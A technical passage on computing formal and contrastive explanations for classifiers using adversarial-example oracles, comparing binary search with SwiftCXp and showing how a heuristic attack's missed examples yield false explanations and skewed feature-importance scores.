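Huang and Marques-Silva illustrate their definitions with a classifier of three real-valued features. It assigns class 1 if 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, and class 0 otherwise. The input is (1, 1, 1), in class 1. For an L∞ radius of 1.2 and an oracle that never misses, the deletion algorithm runs as follows:

| Feature released | Features still fixed | Adversarial example | Decision |
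|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 | (0.4, 1, 1) | keep feature 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | none | drop feature 2 |
| 3 | 1 | (1, 2.2, 2.2) | keep feature 3 |

The explanation is {1, 3}. As long as features 1 and 3 keep their values, changing feature 2 by up to 1.2 does not alter the class.

If the oracle is instead an attack that changes only one feature at a time, it finds the example in the first row but misses the one in the third, where features 2 and 3 must both rise above 1.8. (Fifty random samples would find this corner only about half the time.) The algorithm therefore drops feature 3 and returns {1}. This explanation is false because (1, 2.2, 2.2) keeps the value of feature 1 and belongs to class 0.

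The point (0.4, 1, 1) proves that feature 1 belongs in every explanation. The same reasoning applies to every feature that the algorithm keeps. When the algorithm kept the feature, it had an adversarial example that left all the other fixed features unchanged. That example is still available at the end, because the algorithm only releases more features. A heuristic oracle may miss many examples, so the final set can be too small to guarantee the prediction, but no feature in it can be left out.

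A contrastive explanation answers the opposite question. It is a smallest set of features whose values can change the class within ε when all the others stay fixed, where "smallest" means that no feature can be removed. In the example, the contrastive explanations are {1} and {2, 3}. Any adversarial example provides a starting point, since the features that it changes are enough to change the class. The reliable and unreliable parts are then the other way round:

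| Output | Follows from examples found | Follows from failed searches |
|---|---|---|
| CycleRobust's predictor | each update corrected a real mistake | the predictor is robust on the training set |
| Explanation | no feature can be left out | fixing these features is enough |
| Contrastive explanation | changing these features can change the class | no feature can be left out |

Conclusions that a method draws from adversarial examples generally hold even if its oracle is a heuristic attack, but conclusions it draws from failed searches need a separate proof, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. A user who sees only the method's final output can't tell which parts of it depend on failed searches.

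### Binary search for contrastive explanations

*Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) reduces the number of oracle calls by releasing many features at once. Its algorithm puts the features in order and uses binary search to find the shortest initial stretch whose release allows an adversarial example. The last feature in that stretch must belong to the explanation, and every feature after it can stay fixed. The algorithm then repeats the search on the features before it, keeping the features already selected free.

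If the order in the three-feature example is 2, 3, 1, releasing feature 2 alone allows no adversarial example, but releasing 2 and 3 does, so the algorithm selects feature 3 and fixes feature 1. Releasing feature 3 alone also allows none, so the algorithm adds feature 2 and returns {2, 3}. With the attack that changes one feature at a time, the search would miss the example for {2, 3} and select feature 1. It would then find that feature 1 is enough by itself and return {1}, which happens to be correct.

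If the largest contrastive explanation has k of the m features, binary search takes on the order of k log₂ m calls. An explanation of ten pixels in a 784-pixel image takes about 100 calls instead of 784. The advantage disappears for large explanations. On one MNIST network, where the explanations averaged 186 pixels, binary search made 1,235 calls on average, more than one per pixel.

The paper's faster algorithm, SwiftCXp, tests several stretches in parallel. Near the end, when most of the remaining features probably belong to the explanation, it checks up to 30 of them at the same time and accepts them all if none can be removed. Izza and Marques-Silva compared the two algorithms on networks for MNIST digits and for traffic signs (GTSRB), with a limit of four hours per image:

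| Network | Pixels in the explanation | Binary search: time | Binary search: timeouts | SwiftCXp: calls | SwiftCXp: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 186 | 611 s | 20% | 198 | 588 s |
| MNIST, small fully connected | 66 | 75 s | 35% | 97 | 91 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 572 | – | 100% | 48 | 933 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 216 | – | 100% | 34 | 68 s |
| GTSRB, small convolutional | 130 | – | 100% | 61 | 18 s |

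SwiftCXp used 30 processors and finished on every image. Its call counts are probably rounds of parallel calls, since 34 single calls could hardly show that each of 216 pixels is needed. The times are averages, and those for binary search seem to cover only the images it finished, which would make the real gap on the two smaller MNIST networks wider than the reported one. Even when found quickly, an explanation that lists 572 of 784 pixels is of little use to a person.

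The oracle in these experiments was MN-BaB, a complete verifier, so if it finds no adversarial example, none exists in the region it searched, apart from rounding errors. Replacing it with an attack would be faster but would give up the guarantee that no pixel can be left out. As with Counter-Attack, running an attack first and calling the verifier only when the attack fails would save time and keep the guarantee. Izza and Marques-Silva already save work by considering only the pixels changed by the adversarial example that the first oracle call returns. This left between 49% and 72% of the pixels on the MNIST networks, but 99% on the traffic signs.

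### How one miss spreads

Some users want all the explanations of a prediction, for instance to check whether a sensitive feature such as age appears in any of them. Izza and Marques-Silva list them using a logic solver, which proposes a set of features to release. If the oracle finds an adversarial example, the algorithm shrinks this set to a contrastive explanation. Otherwise, it shrinks the set of fixed features to an ordinary explanation. Each result becomes a constraint that stops the solver from proposing the same case again.

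Through these constraints, the oracle's errors also affect later proposals. In the three-feature example, the correct list has two explanations, {1, 2} and {1, 3}, and two contrastive ones, {1} and {2, 3}. Suppose the solver first proposes to release nothing. With the attack that misses (1, 2.2, 2.2), the algorithm reports {1} as an explanation and adds the constraint that every later proposal must release feature 1. If the solver next proposes to release only feature 1, the algorithm finds the contrastive explanation {1} and adds the constraint that no later proposal may release feature 1. The two constraints contradict each other, so the search ends before the algorithm considers releasing features 2 and 3 together.

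Izza and Marques-Silva also use such lists to score each feature's importance as the share of contrastive explanations that contain it. All three features should score ½, but after the single missed example, feature 1 scores 1 and the other two score 0.
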